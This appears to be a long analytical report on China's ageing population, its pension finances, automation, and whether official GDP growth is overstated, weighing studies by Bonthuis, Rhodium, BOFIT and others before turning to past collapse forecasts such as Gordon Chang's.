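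In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, projected that the reserves of the pension fund for company employees would run out by 2035. Contributions and savings would then no longer cover the whole bill, so the government would have to borrow, raise taxes, subsidise the fund more heavily or cut benefits. Pensions would not stop, though some commentators read the projection that way. The projection was made before the rise in the retirement age and before the national pooling system of 2022, which moves money from provinces with younger workforces to those with older ones.

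Future pension spending is uncertain. Bonthuis and colleagues estimate that without the later retirement age, it would rise from 5.4% of GDP to 15.3% in 2050. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had projected 8.9%. Much of the difference is because the newer estimate uses a later UN projection that shows faster ageing, and assumes that the divisor used to convert individual account balances into monthly pensions stays at 139.

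The higher retirement ages took effect in January 2025 and are being phased in over 15 years.

| Group | Old retirement age | New retirement age by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 63 |
| Women in white-collar jobs | 55 | 58 |
| Women in blue-collar jobs | 50 | 55 |

The minimum contribution period will also rise, from 15 years to 20, between 2030 and 2039. Bonthuis and colleagues estimate that the later retirement ages will cut pension spending in 2050 from 15.3% of GDP to 11.9% and raise GDP that year by 5.6%, equivalent to 0.2 points of extra growth a year. The real gain may be smaller, because the model assumes that everyone works to the new retirement age. Workers who have contributed for long enough can retire up to three years early on an unreduced pension, as long as they have reached the old retirement age, so many men will still be able to stop at 60.

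Raising the retirement age to 65 for everyone would cut spending by another 1.8% of GDP by 2050, and updating the divisor would save up to 1.3%. Both measures are unpopular. Officials proposed a higher retirement age in 2012 and 2013, but the government did not legislate one until 2024.

### What the studies estimate

Bonthuis and colleagues modelled 80 age groups of adults, in urban and rural households, who decide how much to work, spend and save. They used the UN's population projections and kept productivity growth constant, so that any change came from ageing. In the version without later retirement, the number of people aged 20 to 59 falls by 26% between 2024 and 2050, and GDP ends up 18% below its trend.

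In the paper's summary, ageing lowers annual growth by about 2 percentage points between 2024 and 2050. This is how far ageing has reduced the growth rate by the end of the period, not the loss in every year. The average loss is about 0.8 points a year, or a little over half a point once later retirement is included. A loss of 2 points every year would leave GDP about 40% lower in 2050, not 18%.

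Other models give larger losses. Bonthuis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the economist Fan Zhai found that ageing could reduce China's growth by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points a year over five decades. Such models depend heavily on their assumptions about saving, investment and productivity, so evidence from places that have already aged is a useful check.

The most careful evidence of this kind comes from the United States. In *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth*, Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2016) predicted each state's older population from its age structure 10 to 40 years earlier, and compared the predicted ageing with growth in each decade from 1980 to 2010. They used predicted rather than actual ageing because young workers leave states whose economies are doing badly, so slow growth can itself make a state older.

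One study found that a 10% increase in the share of adults aged 60 or over, for example from 24% to 26.4%, lowered GDP per head by 5.5%. A third of the loss came from slower growth in employment. The other two-thirds came from slower growth in output per hour, which growth accounting based only on the number of workers would miss. Wages grew more slowly for workers of all ages, so lower productivity among older people does not fully explain the loss.

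In China the share of adults aged 60 or over will probably rise by about a quarter between 2025 and 2035, from roughly 29% to 37%. If the American result applied, GDP per head would grow about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly. It may not apply, because China's retiring workers have much less schooling than their replacements, so their retirement should reduce productivity less than the retirement of experienced Americans does. Maestas and colleagues also caution that results for states may not hold for a whole country, since their method does not capture national policy responses to ageing.

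| Estimate | What it covers | Growth lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth accounting | The fall in working-age population alone | 0.4 points in 2025, about 0.5 to 2040 |
| Bonthuis and colleagues | Model of China, 2024–50 | 0.8 points, or just over 0.5 with later retirement |
| Zhai | Model of China over five decades | 1.1 to 1.4 points |
| Maestas and colleagues | American result applied to China, 2025–35 | About 1.2 points of GDP per head |

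A reasonable estimate is therefore that ageing will take between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points off annual growth. The lower end seems more likely over the next decade, while schooling is still improving and there are still workers to move off farms. Even a loss of 1.5 points would leave China growing at more than 3% a year if other conditions stayed as they were in 2025. They probably won't, since the IMF expects returns on investment and productivity growth to weaken too, according to its annual review of the economy, *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026).

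### Robots as a substitute for workers

A shortage of workers gives firms a reason to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that faster-ageing countries adopted more robots and developed more automation technology. The response was strongest in industries that rely on middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories. Ageing alone explained 35% of the difference between countries in robot adoption, according to MIT News. The same economists had found in 2017 that ageing countries did not grow more slowly than others, and automation may be why. But few of the countries they studied had aged as fast as China will.

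China is automating faster than any other country. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), citing the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the new robots. The country already had around 2 million robots in use, about 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

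Robots are spread more thinly than these totals suggest. The IFR estimates that China had 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, compared with 307 in the United States and 231 in the European Union, and ranked 22nd in the world. An earlier IFR ranking put China third, with 470, but the federation has since adopted updated official figures that show many more people working in Chinese manufacturing. The low density leaves plenty of room for further automation.

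China still installs too few robots to replace the workers it is losing. If each robot installed in 2025 did the work of six people, they would replace about 2.1 million workers, a third of that year's 6.6 million fall in the working-age population. Each would have to do the work of nearly 19 people to make up the whole fall. Industrial robots also work mainly in factories, while ageing increases the need for nurses and carers. Chinese officials told the IMF that they expect artificial intelligence to raise productivity and to be used more in services, which would help with work that robots cannot do.

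Automation helps output more than it helps pensions. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that productivity rose but labour's share of income fell in industries that are easier to automate. Chinese pension contributions come from wages, so a factory that replaces workers with robots can produce more while paying less into the pension fund. The government could make up the difference by taxing profits or consumption.

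### The Japanese comparison

Japan's working-age population peaked in the mid-1990s and fell by about 14% between 1991 and 2019. Over the same period, GDP grew by 0.83% a year, against 2.58% in the United States. Many writers took this slow growth as proof that Japan had mismanaged its economy.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues divided GDP by the number of people aged 15 to 64 and found a much smaller gap, with Japan growing by 1.39% a year and the United States by 1.65%. Demography therefore accounts for most of the difference in total growth. From 1998 to 2019 Japan grew slightly faster than the United States per working-age adult, by 31.9% in total against 29.5%. An increase in older people working does not explain this result, because the share of Japanese aged 65 or over in the labour force was 25.3% in both 1991 and 2019.

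Japan's experience suggests that a country can lose working-age people for decades without its output collapsing or its political system falling, though it does not show that ageing is harmless. Japan's growth in the 1990s was weaker than its shrinking workforce can explain, which fits Hayashi and Prescott's finding that productivity growth had weakened. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues stress that total GDP still matters for public debt and pensions, because a government repays its debts from taxes on the whole economy. Japan's public debt is now more than twice its GDP.

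According to BOFIT, China has about as many people aged 65 or over for each person aged 15 to 64 as Japan had in the mid-1990s, and this ratio should reach Japan's current level before 2050. China is ageing only a little faster than Japan did, as the ratio took 19 years to double in Japan and should take 17 in China.

China and Japan differ more in income. In 1995 Japan's output per head was higher than America's at market exchange rates, while China's is now about a sixth of the American level. China therefore has less wealth to spend on its old people, but more scope to grow by adopting technology and methods richer countries already use. Japan had largely used up that kind of growth by 1990.

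By a rough calculation, China's changing age structure directly takes about half a percentage point a year from growth in income per head, because the working-age population will fall by about 0.9% a year and the total population by about 0.4% a year over the next decade. Growth in output per working-age adult would have to fall to about 2% for growth in income per head to drop to 1.5%, the rate that marks stagnation. Output per working-age adult grew by well over 5% in 2025 on official figures, so catch-up growth still protects China from stagnation. In Japan it grew by 1.39% a year after the country had caught up, so China could stagnate if its productivity growth weakened to Japanese levels while it was still much poorer.

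### Could ageing cause a crisis?

The best argument that ageing could cause a crisis is that it weakens several parts of the economy at once. Fewer young couples means fewer home buyers, so prices and land sales fall. Local governments, which rely on land revenue and have heavy debts, then have less money just as pension deficits grow. If they could not repay their loans, banks would lose money. Slower growth would also make these debts harder to repay.

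On the IMF's broad measure, China's debt was about 127% of GDP in 2025. At that level, each percentage point off nominal growth adds around 1.2 points to the debt ratio each year. The IMF expects the ratio to reach 163% in 2034, even with later retirement.

The argument is weakest on timing. Pension spending should rise by about 6.5% of GDP between 2024 and 2050, or an average of 0.25% of GDP a year. The government's deficit, on the IMF's broad measure, widened by more than four times that yearly average in 2025 alone. Because the pension cost rises so slowly, the government has time to respond, though it may also be tempted to delay.

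The population of home-buying age is falling too slowly to explain the property slump. Home sales have more than halved since 2021, while the number of women aged 25 to 34, the age at which many couples buy a first home, will fall by only 13% between 2025 and 2030. The slump is already a test of much of the argument for collapse, since land-sale revenue fell from 2.4% of GDP in 2020 to 0.7% in 2025 and no systemic banking crisis followed. Ageing will make it harder for the market to recover, but the sharpest fall in land-sale revenue has probably already happened.

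China's government can also still borrow easily. The IMF judges the risk to public finances to be moderate, because domestic savings are ample and interest rates are low. The government paid about 1.8% on ten-year bonds in 2025. That advantage could shrink as more people retire and spend their savings, so a debt crisis linked to ageing is more plausible in the 2040s than in the next few years.

Even a severe shock would probably not cause output to collapse. In 2024 the IMF estimated that a shock as bad as the global financial crisis would leave China's GDP 5.4% below its expected level after five years. On the IMF's current growth projections, the economy would still be roughly 15% larger than at the start of those five years.

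Ageing could cause political trouble sooner than a financial crisis, because the simplest way to save money is to cut old people's benefits. In February 2023 retirees in Wuhan and Dalian protested after their cities reduced payments into personal medical accounts. The protests stayed local, but a government that must choose between larger deficits and smaller benefits will face that anger again.

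## How GDP growth is calculated, and whether it is overstated

A loss of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year to ageing matters much more if China is growing at 3% than at 5%. The NBS reported growth of 5.0% for 2025 and 4.6% for the first three quarters of 2026. Outside estimates for 2025 go as low as 2.5%. Most of the disagreement concerns how statisticians adjust for price changes and how much China is really investing.

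### From value added to real growth

China's National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) calculates quarterly GDP from production. It estimates each industry's value added, meaning what the industry sells minus what it buys from other industries, and adds up the results. Its *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Third Quarter of 2025* describes two other methods that in principle give the same total. One adds up incomes (pay, net taxes on production, depreciation and business surplus), and the other adds up final spending (consumption, gross capital formation and net exports). The headline growth rate comes from production, while most critics work from spending data.

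The official release for January to September 2026, carried by 中国网 as *国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026), has enough detail to recalculate the headline growth rate. Each sector contributes roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate.

| Sector | Value added (trillion yuan) | Share of GDP | Real growth | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 5.9 | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.20 |
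| Industry and construction | 38.4 | 35.8% | 3.8% | 1.36 |
| Services | 62.8 | 58.7% | 5.2% | 3.05 |
| Whole economy | 107.1 | 100% | 4.6% | 4.6 |

Services supply two-thirds of the growth and are the hardest part to measure. Statisticians can count cars or tonnes of steel every month, but they have no comparable measure for legal advice or property management. The NBS therefore estimates much of the quarterly figure from related indicators, such as freight volumes and the revenue of larger firms. It then revises the estimate using annual accounts and an economic census held every five years. The census for 2023 raised that year's GDP by 2.7%, and the one for 2004 raised it by 16.8%. The first published level of GDP has therefore tended to be too low, though the growth rate may still be inaccurate.

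Real growth leaves out price changes. For some industries the NBS divides value added by a price index. For others, such as transport, it scales the previous year's value added by the change in volume. Either way, the result for the whole economy fits this formula:

real growth = (1 + nominal growth) ÷ (1 + price rise) − 1

Suppose output in current prices grows by 6% and prices actually rise by 3%. Real growth is 1.06 ÷ 1.03 − 1, or 2.9%. If the price index rises by only 1%, calculated real growth is 5.0%, even though all sales were reported correctly.

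When prices are falling, errors in measuring them can make the official growth rate too high or too low, though people often assume it is too high. In 2025 nominal GDP grew by about 4% and the GDP deflator fell by about 1%, which gives real growth of 5%. Real growth would have been 4% if prices had actually been flat, and 6% if they had fallen by 2%.

Prices have since started rising. Xinhua reported that GDP in the first three quarters of 2026 was 5.7 trillion yuan higher than a year earlier. That is nominal growth of about 5.6%, which implies that the deflator rose by about 1%. The change came in the second quarter, when nominal growth was 5.9% and real growth was 4.3%, according to KPMG's *China Economic Monitor Q3 2026* (2026).

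Outside farming, the NBS also uses a shortcut that distorts growth when the prices of materials and finished goods move apart. It adjusts an industry's value added for changes in the price of what the industry sells, but not of what it buys. For example, a factory that sells goods for 100 yuan and spends 70 on materials has a value added of 30. The next year it makes the same quantity, but its selling price falls by 2% and its materials cost 5% less. Value added is now 98 − 66.5 = 31.5. Dividing by the selling price index of 0.98 gives 32.1, so the factory seems to have grown by 7% even though its real output has not changed.

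This error, one of the usual reasons for thinking that growth is overstated, inflated growth when materials were getting cheaper faster than finished goods. In 2026 it should understate growth instead. Factory-gate prices rose by 2.3% in the first three quarters, while the prices factories paid for materials, fuel and power rose by 3.6%. With those changes, the same factory would seem to have shrunk by 3%. The true effect is smaller, because factories also buy services whose prices have risen less.

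### Targets, careers and provincial figures

Growth targets have given local officials good reason to exaggerate GDP. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders with faster growth were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Jeremy Wallace (2016) compared provinces' reported GDP with their electricity use, which is harder to fake, and found that GDP growth exceeded growth in electricity use by more in years when the provincial leadership changed.

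In 2012 the provinces' GDP figures added up to about 11% more than the national figure. Li Keqiang, later premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that provincial GDP was "man-made", and that electricity use, rail freight and bank lending were better guides. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning, in the north-east, admitted that officials there had falsified fiscal data for years. In 2018 a development zone in Tianjin cut its reported GDP for 2016 by a third.

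In response, the National Bureau of Statistics took over the calculation of provincial GDP in 2019. It cut Tianjin's reported 2018 GDP by 29% and Shandong's by 13%. Provincial totals have roughly matched the national one since then.

Central compilation weakens provincial governors' motive to overstate growth, but not the national government's. Official growth was 5.2% in 2023 and 5.0% in both 2024 and 2025, against a target of "around 5%" each year. Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025) calls that pace implausibly steady. However, the NBS also reported growth of 3.0% for 2022, well below the target of about 5.5%.

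Local officials still exaggerate growth. Rosen, Wright and colleagues (2025) report in *China's Economy*, an annual review by Rhodium Group, that in December 2025 *People's Daily* quoted Xi on its front page telling local officials to stop inflating growth to win promotion.

### Smoothing

The best-established criticism of China's GDP figures is that officials smoothed them, reporting too little growth in good years and too much in bad ones. Smoothing hides recessions but doesn't necessarily overstate average growth.

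Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu (2016) tested official growth figures against household budgets. As families get richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on food, especially on staples such as grain. Comparing families in the same year shows how the food share falls with income, so the fall in the average share over time can be used to estimate how much richer families have become. They applied this method to urban households between 1995 and 2011. In the late 1990s, families' spending shifted away from food faster than official growth in consumption would predict, so growth was understated. In the 2000s it was overstated, because true inflation was higher than the official rate. The method assumes that tastes did not change for other reasons, such as new products or worries about food safety, but an error of that kind would be unlikely to switch direction between the two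 decades.

John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel (2021) checked Chinese statistics against trading partners' records of their exports to China, which Chinese officials do not control. A country buys more from abroad when its economy speeds up, so they looked for the mix of Chinese indicators that best matched those exports. They chose eight, including electricity, retail sales and industrial production, and concluded that Chinese statistics had become more reliable over time. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes the resulting index as the China Cyclical Activity Tracker. The tracker measures how far activity is above or below its own trend, so it cannot show whether trend growth is 5% or 3%.

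*Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?*, a study by Federal Reserve Board economists (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that recent official growth does not appear to be overstated. It estimates growth from the movement shared by a large set of indicators, including property data and other countries' exports to China. On this measure, Chinese growth fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then rebounded by about as much, while the official rate barely moved. Since the pandemic began, the two have stayed close, and both were around 5% in the last quarters of 2024.

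Two features of their method limit that conclusion. They assume that official GDP is a good guide to the long-run trend and use the other indicators only for the ups and downs around it, so if the NBS had added 2 points to growth every year, their indicator would have included the same 2 points. They also argue that GDP is no longer suspiciously smooth, because the variability of Chinese growth over five years has risen to about the middle of a group of 109 countries. But the five years to the end of 2024 include the lockdown slump of 2020 and the rebound of 2021. The comparison will be a better test of whether the smoothing has stopped once those quarters drop out of the five-year period.

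### Growth that is too high on average

Persistent overstatement is harder to detect than smoothing, because researchers need an indicator whose long-run relation to GDP is known. The indicator's own data can also be wrong. Yicai's *Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?* recounts that in 2001 the economist Thomas Rawski argued that China's true growth was only a third of the official rate, while Carsten Holz, who reviewed the NBS's data and procedures, disagreed. Rawski's best-known evidence was that reported energy use fell between 1997 and 2000 while official GDP rose by a quarter. Chinese statisticians later raised the energy figures substantially, because many small coal mines that officials had ordered to close had kept producing. Growth may still have been overstated in those years, but much of the contradiction came from undercounted energy use.

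Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song (2019) re-estimated the output of industrial, wholesale and retail firms from value-added tax receipts. Firms pay this tax on roughly the difference between their sales and their purchases. Local officials have little reason to invent receipts, since they would have to send Beijing a share of money they never collected. The researchers found that the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) had already been cutting the provinces' claims by an average of 5% of GDP, and that its cuts were about right until 2008. After that, local officials exaggerated more, but the NBS did not increase its cuts. The researchers estimate that national growth between 2008 and 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than reported, or about 6.5% instead of a little over 8%.

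This is the most detailed evidence of sustained overstatement, but tax receipts also change with enforcement and tax rules, and China extended value-added tax to services between 2012 and 2016. The four economists got a similar result from other indicators, such as electricity and freight. However, the overstatement they measured came from a failure to correct exaggerated provincial figures. That problem should have shrunk after the NBS took over provincial accounts in 2019, so their 1.7 points cannot simply be subtracted from growth in 2025.

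Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2020) used satellite images of lights at night, which are harder to manipulate than tax data, to decide how much weight to give each of Li Keqiang's three indicators. They gave bank lending more weight than commentators usually did, and rail freight less. Many observers had taken the sharp fall in freight in 2015, when coal and steel slumped, as a sign of a hidden recession. With the new weights, estimated growth was no lower than the official rate and possibly higher.

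Luis Martínez (2022) used the same kind of pictures to compare lights with GDP in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. For the same increase in lights, autocracies reported a larger increase in GDP than democracies did, and he estimated that they overstate annual growth by about 35%. Applied to China's 5.0%, that would mean true growth of 3.7%. But the estimate is an average for autocracies, and some may exaggerate far more than China. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Clark and his co-authors used differences among Chinese indicators, while Martínez used differences between political systems.

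### Three answers for 2025

For 2025 the most useful estimates come from BOFIT and Rhodium Group. BOFIT accepts China's nominal GDP and doubts only the price adjustment. It builds seven alternative deflators using two methods and publishes the average of the resulting growth rates. Its growth estimate for 2025 is about 1 percentage point below the official 5.0%, and its fourth-quarter estimate is 3.3%, against an official 4.5%, according to figures quoted in Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026).

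The estimates behind the average vary widely. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 44/2025* (2025) reports average growth of 3.5% for the third quarter of 2025 using one group of deflators and 5.7% using the other. The higher figure is above the official 4.8% because those deflators showed prices falling unusually fast. BOFIT says that a long period of falling prices makes growth hard to estimate. Its one-point gap is a reasonable central guess, but not a measurement.

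Rosen and colleagues estimate that China's GDP grew by 2.5% to 3.0% in 2025. They calculate GDP from the spending side, using retail sales, government budgets, customs data and indicators of construction and credit. The table compares their estimates with the full-year contributions to growth in the NBS's communiqué for 2025.

| Contribution to growth in 2025 (points) | NBS | Rhodium |
|---|---|---|
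| Consumption | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Gross capital formation | 0.8 | −1.2 to −0.7 |
| Net exports | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GDP growth | 5.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 |

The two sides agree about trade, and about three-quarters of their disagreement is over investment. The accuracy of Rhodium's estimate therefore depends mostly on its view that investment fell. The firm supports that view with evidence that doesn't depend on the monthly investment figures. Property sales, new building starts and land sales all fell by more than 20% in 2025, and lending to households and private firms grew at some of the slowest rates on record.

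Rosen and colleagues also make a weaker argument from history, that no economy has recorded 5% growth during years of persistent deflation. The United States grew fast while prices fell during much of the 1870s and 1880s, although the records are poor and the country was industrialising. The argument also applies less to 2026, now that the deflator is rising.

Rhodium's second argument is about the mix of industries in the economy. Rhodium Group's *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% Growth* (2026) reports that property, some kinds of infrastructure and petrol cars have shrunk from 23% to 17% of GDP, while electric vehicles, batteries, solar power, artificial intelligence, robotics and new power construction have grown only from 5.5% to 6.3%. The NBS credits "new growth drivers" with more than 40% of growth in the first three quarters of 2026. Both sets of figures can be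 true because they cover different groups of industries. Still, Rhodium's comparison shows that the boom in electric cars and batteries cannot by itself have replaced what property lost.

The studies disagree less than headlines suggest, because most of them answer different questions.

| Study | Years | What it can detect | Finding on official growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and co-authors | 1995–2011 | Smoothing | Too low in the 1990s, too high in the 2000s |
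| Chen, Hsieh and co-authors | 2008–16 | Average overstatement | 1.7 points a year too high |
| Clark and co-authors | Up to 2015 | Hidden recession | Not too high |
| Martínez | 1992–2013 | Average for autocracies | About 35% too high |
| Barcelona and colleagues | Up to 2024 | Smoothing, but not a constant error | Smoothed before 2020, accurate since |
| BOFIT | 2025 | Errors in prices | About 1 point too high |
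| Rosen and colleagues | 2025 | Errors in any kind of spending | 2 to 2.5 points too high |

The NBS replies that its national figures don't depend on local governments' claims. Since 2012 larger firms have sent their data directly to Beijing through an online system, and the quarterly growth rate does not use the monthly investment figures at all. These are fair points, but they don't resolve doubts about the deflator or explain how China sells so much output when investment appears to be falling. On this evidence, growth in 2025 was probably below 5%, and about 4% is more likely than 2.5%, unless investment really did fall as Rhodium believes.

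### The investment puzzle

In the first three quarters of 2026, GDP rose by 4.6% while fixed-asset investment fell by 7.2%. By October the year-to-date fall in investment had reached 8.1%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. This puzzling combination of rising GDP and falling investment began in the summer of 2025. Advisor Perspectives' *China's Investment Crash Puzzles Economists, Threatens Growth* (2025) estimated that investment in October that year fell more than 11% from a year earlier, the worst month since the first Covid lockdowns.

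The 7.2% fall doesn't prove that the GDP figures are false, because it can't be applied directly to GDP. Gross capital formation was 38.8% of GDP in 2025, so a 7.2% fall would take 2.8 points off growth, whereas in the official accounts it adds more than 1 point. Replacing the official contribution with that fall would reduce growth in 2026 to between 0.3% and 0.7%, well below Rhodium's own forecast of 1.0% to 2.5%.

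The two investment measures cover different things. The table draws on the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Investment in Fixed Assets in 2025* and on *投資と資本形成の乖離をどう見るか* (2026), an analysis of the gap between the measures by Naoki Tsukioka, an economist at the Japanese bank Mizuho.

| | Fixed-asset investment | Gross capital formation |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchases | Included | Left out |
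| Second-hand buildings and equipment | Included | Left out |
| Changes in inventories | Left out | Included |
| Smallest project | 5 million yuan, except in property | No minimum |
| When spending counts | As work proceeds | When ownership changes hands |
| Prices | Current | Constant, for growth rates |

The measures used to move together loosely. After adjusting for prices, Tsukioka calculates a correlation of 0.56 between them from 2015 to mid-2026, but only 0.13 since 2023. The equivalent correlation between retail sales and the consumption component of GDP is 0.92.

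Price changes helped explain the gap in 2025 but make it wider in 2026. Trivium China's *China's fixed asset investment* pointed out that producer prices were 2.9% lower in the third quarter of 2025, so a 6.6% fall in the value of investment was only a 3.7% fall in real terms. Producer prices are now rising, so by the same method the 7.2% fall in the first three quarters of 2026 becomes a real fall of about 9%.

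Land sales explain part of the gap between fixed-asset investment and GDP. Buying land from a local government creates nothing new, so it counts towards fixed-asset investment but not GDP. Local governments sold about 1.4 trillion yuan of land in the first half of 2025, equal to nearly 6% of reported fixed-asset investment. Land revenue fell by 31.5% in the first half of 2026. Even if all of it had counted as investment, that drop would explain less than 2 percentage points of the 6% fall in fixed-asset investment. Mark Kruger, an economist writing in Yicai's *Q2 GDP* (2026), considers land accounting, together with restocking, the most likely reason for the gap. These figures better support The Economist's *China's weak investment numbers may reflect politics, not performance*, which argues that land and inventories are too small to explain it.

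Stocks of unsold goods could account for some of the rise in capital formation. Industrial inventories were 9.5% higher on average in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, the fastest growth since the pandemic. Tsukioka estimates that inventory investment is only about 2% of capital formation, but that doubling it would add about 0.9 points to GDP growth. This kind of growth is temporary, since firms eventually have to sell the goods or cut production. Much of the restocking was of imported materials, according to Yicai. These add nothing to GDP, because they raise capital formation and lower net exports by the same amount.

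The NBS said in April 2026 that fixed-asset investment already includes software, databases and research. By that account, software isn't the explanation, although the AI boom makes it seem promising.

Investment in equipment rose by 8.9% in the first ten months and added 1.5 points to the change in total investment, the National Bureau of Statistics reported, and investment in intellectual property rose by 9.2%. For total investment to fall by 8.1%, everything else, mainly building work and land, must have fallen by about 15%. Yet value added in construction shrank by only about 4% in each of the first two quarters. Land and slow completion of projects may explain some of the difference, but an overstatement would be easiest to hide in this part of the accounts.

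The monthly investment figures may be at fault instead. Local governments exaggerated investment for years, and some of today's fall may come from nonexistent projects dropping out of the data. Oman Observer's *Historic shift underway in China's economy* reports that Goldman Sachs called most of the 2025 downturn "a statistical correction of previously overreported data". The published totals support this view. The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) reported investment of 37.2 trillion yuan for the first three quarters of 2025 and 33.4 trillion for the same months of 2026, a fall of 10%. The NBS gives the fall as 7.2% because it calculates growth "on a comparable basis", a term it uses in *Investment in Fixed Assets from January to April 2026*. The lower rate implies that the NBS removed more than a trillion yuan from the 2025 total. If some false projects remain in the adjusted 2025 total,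 the true fall is smaller than 7.2%.

Officials may also have begun to under-report new projects. Since July 2025 Beijing has campaigned against "involution", its word for ruinous price wars among manufacturers that have built too many factories. Local officials who used to benefit from reporting a new battery plant might now do better to leave it out. Andrew Batson of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics suggested a similar political explanation, according to The Economist. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the evidence would be projects missing from the reports.

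Some of the fall in investment is real, whatever the size of the error. Property developers are still cutting back, the campaign has discouraged new factories, and local governments are using borrowed money to repay old debts. Trivium China calculated that by late 2025 local governments had spent about 1.32 trillion yuan of that year's bond money on hidden debts, half a trillion more than the finance ministry had set aside for the purpose. The NBS blamed storms, floods and cautious companies in September, and changes in the structure of the economy in November. These are reasons for investment to fall, but they do not explain why capital formation has risen. Rosen and colleagues complained of the same omission a year earlier.

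### What exports can account for

China's goods surplus widened by only about 0.2 trillion yuan, or 0.2% of GDP, in the first three quarters of 2026, even though strong exports are the usual explanation for how the country can grow while it invests less. Exports rose by 16.4%, or 3.3 trillion yuan (about 3% of GDP), but imports rose by 22.3%, or 3.1 trillion yuan. According to Yicai, chips and computers made up almost half of the increase in imports in the second quarter and 43% of the increase in exports, so part of the export boom consists of foreign components passing through Chinese factories.

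Net exports add more than 0.2 points in the official accounts because those accounts use constant prices. If the prices of imported oil, copper and chips have risen faster than the prices of Chinese exports, the surplus has grown more in volume than in value. Tsukioka gives the official contribution as 0.8 points in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9 a year earlier. For the first three quarters, the National Bureau of Statistics said that domestic demand supplied more than 70% of growth, so even on the official figures net exports contributed less than 1.4 of the 4.6 points, or under a third.

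Consumption supplied 46.7% of growth in the first three quarters, or 2.1 percentage points, according to 第一财经's *商务部：前三季度最终消费支出对经济增长的贡献率为46.7%* (2026). If domestic demand supplied between 70% and 80% of growth, capital formation added between 1.1 and 1.5 points. Capital formation had added 1.7 points in the first half, so its contribution in the third quarter alone must have been much smaller, between zero and 1.2 points. The official accounts may therefore have begun to show the slump in investment.

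Real household spending per head rose by 2.7%. In 2025 Rosen and colleagues estimated that a 4.7% rise added about 2 points to growth, so a 2.7% rise should add a little over 1 point. Government consumption would have to supply nearly all of the remaining point of consumption's contribution, yet total government spending grew by only 1% in the first five months. The household survey leaves out some spending that GDP includes, such as medical care paid for by the state, and government spending may have picked up after May. Still, up to a point of the growth attributed to consumption is hard to trace, in addition to the doubt about investment.

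These figures also allow a rough update of the outside estimates. Replacing capital formation's contribution to the official 4.6% growth with the fall of 0.5 to 1.0 points that Rhodium forecast for 2026 gives growth of 2.1% to 3.0%. If BOFIT's one-point gap still applied, growth would be 3.6%, though rising prices may have changed the gap.

### If true growth were 3%

If China is really growing at 3%, the consequences depend on where the error lies. If the deflator is wrong, living standards have risen more slowly than officials say, but nominal GDP, tax receipts, company profits and the ratio of debt to GDP are unchanged. If output itself is overstated, as Rhodium's view of investment implies, the economy is smaller and its debts are larger relative to GDP. Rhodium believes that GDP fell in 2022. Even assuming no growth that year, its estimates for 2023 to 2025 imply that the economy has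 grown by about 7% since 2021, compared with 19% in official figures. That would make it about 10% smaller than reported.

Public debt on the IMF's broad measure would then be about 141% of GDP, not 127%. If nominal growth were 2 points lower than the official rate, the ratio would rise by roughly another 2.5 points each year. It could be near 200% by 2034, compared with the 163% the IMF expects using official growth. That would make an eventual debt crisis more likely, but it doesn't show when one would happen, and correcting GDP doesn't change the interest the government owes each year.

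With growth of 3%, China would be much closer to stagnation. Because the population is falling by 0.2% a year, output per head would be growing by 3.2%, still about twice the 1.5% that marks stagnation. Output per working-age adult would be growing by about 3.8% a year, against a danger level of about 2%. That leaves much less room for ageing and weaker productivity than the official figures do. At 1.0%, the bottom of Rhodium's range for 2026, China would already be below the stagnation threshold, although stagnation is judged over a decade rather than a single year. China would also take longer to become prosperous, because an economy takes more than 23 years to double at 3% growth, compared with 14 at 5%.

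Overstated growth figures would lend less support to forecasts of a sudden collapse. Growth would still have to fall by about 13 points within a year for output to collapse, compared with 14 points on the official figures. If growth has averaged 3% or less since 2022, China has gone through the worst of its property slump at that rate without a systemic banking crisis or a change of regime. Forecasters who claim both that the figures are false and that China cannot survive 3% growth have to explain how it has done so for four years.

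Exposure of the false figures is also unlikely to trigger a collapse. Liaoning's admission in 2017 that it had falsified data and the removal of more than a quarter of Tianjin's GDP from the official figures did not cause a run on local banks. Lenders and companies there already knew how much business they were doing.

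## What the collapse forecasts said and what happened

Forecasters of collapse often identified a real weakness, such as insolvent banks or an overbuilt property market, but misjudged what it would lead to and when. Forecasts of slower growth were much more accurate, and many forecasts of continued rapid growth also failed.

### Gordon Chang

*The Coming Collapse of China* (Chang, 2001) gave the People's Republic "five years, perhaps ten" before it fell. Chang had practised law in China and Hong Kong for almost 20 years. In *Author Q & A* in 2006, he defined collapse as the Communist Party losing power and predicted it would happen by 2011.

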